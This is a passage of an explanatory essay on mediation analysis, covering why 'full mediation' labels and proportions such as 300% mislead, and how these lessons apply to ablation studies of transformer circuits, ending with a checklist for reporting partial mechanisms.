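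Rucker and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers found a second mediator after the first appeared to mediate the effect fully. Participants listed either two or ten positive thoughts about an issue. Those who listed ten had less favourable attitudes, by 1.18 points. Lower confidence in their thoughts accounted for 0.71 points of this difference. Because the other 0.47 was not statistically significant, confidence by convention fully mediated the effect, although it accounted for only 60% of it. When the researchers added the negative thoughts that had come to mind unasked, these accounted for 0.84 points. The two mediators together then accounted for about 1.4 points, more than the total effect, and the direct effect was small, statistically insignificant and in the opposite direction.

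An opposing path can also make mediation look full. For example, intelligence may improve performance through ability but worsen it through boredom. If a researcher measures only ability, the harm from boredom may cancel any other benefit of intelligence, leaving a direct effect close to zero.

Rucker and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the indirect effect instead of labelling mediation "full". They argue that nobody can establish full mediation, because that would require measuring every possible mediator without error. At most, a researcher can conclude that other large mediators are unlikely. Having less data also makes it easier to label mediation "full", just as it makes the statistical tests for ideal circuits easier to pass.

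### A proportion of 300%

A percentage avoids these labels but becomes unstable when the total effect is small. *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models* notes that researchers report the proportion mediated more often than any other effect-size measure for these models, even though it needs large samples, large effects or both.

Suppose the indirect effect is 3 and the direct effect is −2. The total effect is 1, so the proportion mediated is 300%. This means that another path cancels two-thirds of what the mediator contributes. The table changes only the direct effect:

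| Indirect effect | Direct effect | Total effect | Proportion mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 300% |
| 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 600% |
| 3 | −2.9 | 0.1 | 3,000% |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | Undefined |
| 3 | −3.1 | −0.1 | −3,000% |

The mediator contributes the same amount in every row. If the direct effect were −2.9 ± 0.2, a study could report almost any large proportion, positive or negative.

*Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, which covers methods that use genetic variants to estimate causal effects, reports similar results from simulations. The proportions were implausible when there was no true total effect, and varied widely when the total effect was weak. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* advises against using the proportion when the effects have opposite signs or are very small, and suggests reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval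 instead. This advice would also suit the garden-path circuit that scored 348%.

### Which rules carry over to neural networks

Anyone with access to a network's weights can set any activation to any value and repeat a run exactly. This removes several problems that the medical rules address. In a medical study, people with different levels of a mediator may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Setting an activation directly breaks its link with any such confounder. The order of events is also clear, because a transformer's earlier layers always run before its later ones. By contrast, *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* cites a review in which more than half of the studies measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time, so the data could not show which came first.

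Researchers still need to specify whether they used noising or denoising, and whether they were testing for a mechanism, as Hanna and Mueller were, or estimating its share of the behaviour, as Zhang and colleagues were. Repeating the experiment with another ablation can serve as a sensitivity analysis. Researchers should also report uncertainty, because results can vary between prompts even when a run is exactly repeatable.

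Three problems remain even with complete access. One is that the choice of baseline input partly determines the effect. Medical researchers also have to choose a comparison treatment for a trial, but it is normally one a patient could receive, whereas an average activation does not correspond to any input.

Interactions are another problem. *A06 — Do-Calculus Mediation (NDE / NIE)*, an online guide to measuring mediation in transformers, adds the direct and indirect effects to get the total. It classes a component as a strong mediator if its indirect effect is more than 70% of the total, and as mostly bypassed if it is below 30%. For the two redundant heads in the opening section, this method gives each head a direct and an indirect effect of zero, although the total effect is 4 points, so both would count as mostly bypassed. The guide does warn that path-specific effects may not add up.

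In the name-completion circuit, interactions also differ between pairs of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head that detects the repeated name. In every pair, removing either head made the other matter less. The S-inhibition heads interact differently with the two negative name movers. Removing a single S-inhibition head, L8H6, halved the harm done by both negative name movers. So a head's share of the behaviour depends on what the other heads are doing.

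Finally, researchers can measure every component of a network without measuring every combination. *Case Study*, a web page that grades the evidence for the name-completion circuit, lists twelve combinations of an ablated circuit and a task but gives a figure for only one. Researchers also leave some parts alone by design, such as the MLPs in the name-completion test and the attention patterns in attribution graphs.

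### What a report of a partial mechanism needs

Mueller and colleagues complain that most interpretability studies use ad hoc evaluations, and they argue for more standardised ones. The following list is a synthesis, not a published standard, and each item names its source.

1. The metric and the denominator. Lee and colleagues ask authors to state the scale of each effect. *Case Study* shows how easily readers can confuse two quantities. It gives 87% both as the share that the name-completion circuit recovers alone and as the drop when researchers ablate the circuit, but Wang and colleagues' figure is only the former.
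2. The ablation, including the replacement values, the token positions, and whether it applies to components or connections. Miller and colleagues showed that these choices can move one circuit's score from below 0% to above 100%.
3. The spread across prompts as well as the uncertainty of the average. Miller and colleagues found large differences between prompts, and Lee and colleagues ask for uncertainty estimates.
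4. The joint effect with known alternatives. Wang and colleagues' removal of all three name movers and Zhang and colleagues' frozen heads are both models for this.
5. A matched control. Zhang and colleagues used heads from the same blocks, and Li and Subramani used the stricter comparison of a circuit from another task.
6. The size of the remainder, next to the headline claim. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured the rest of the layer as well as their direction, and Rucker and colleagues recommend effect sizes in place of labels.

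Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements provide most of what such a report on the name-completion circuit would need, including the circuit's recovered share, 61%. A full report would also give the spread of that share across prompts and the share that random sets of 26 heads recover.
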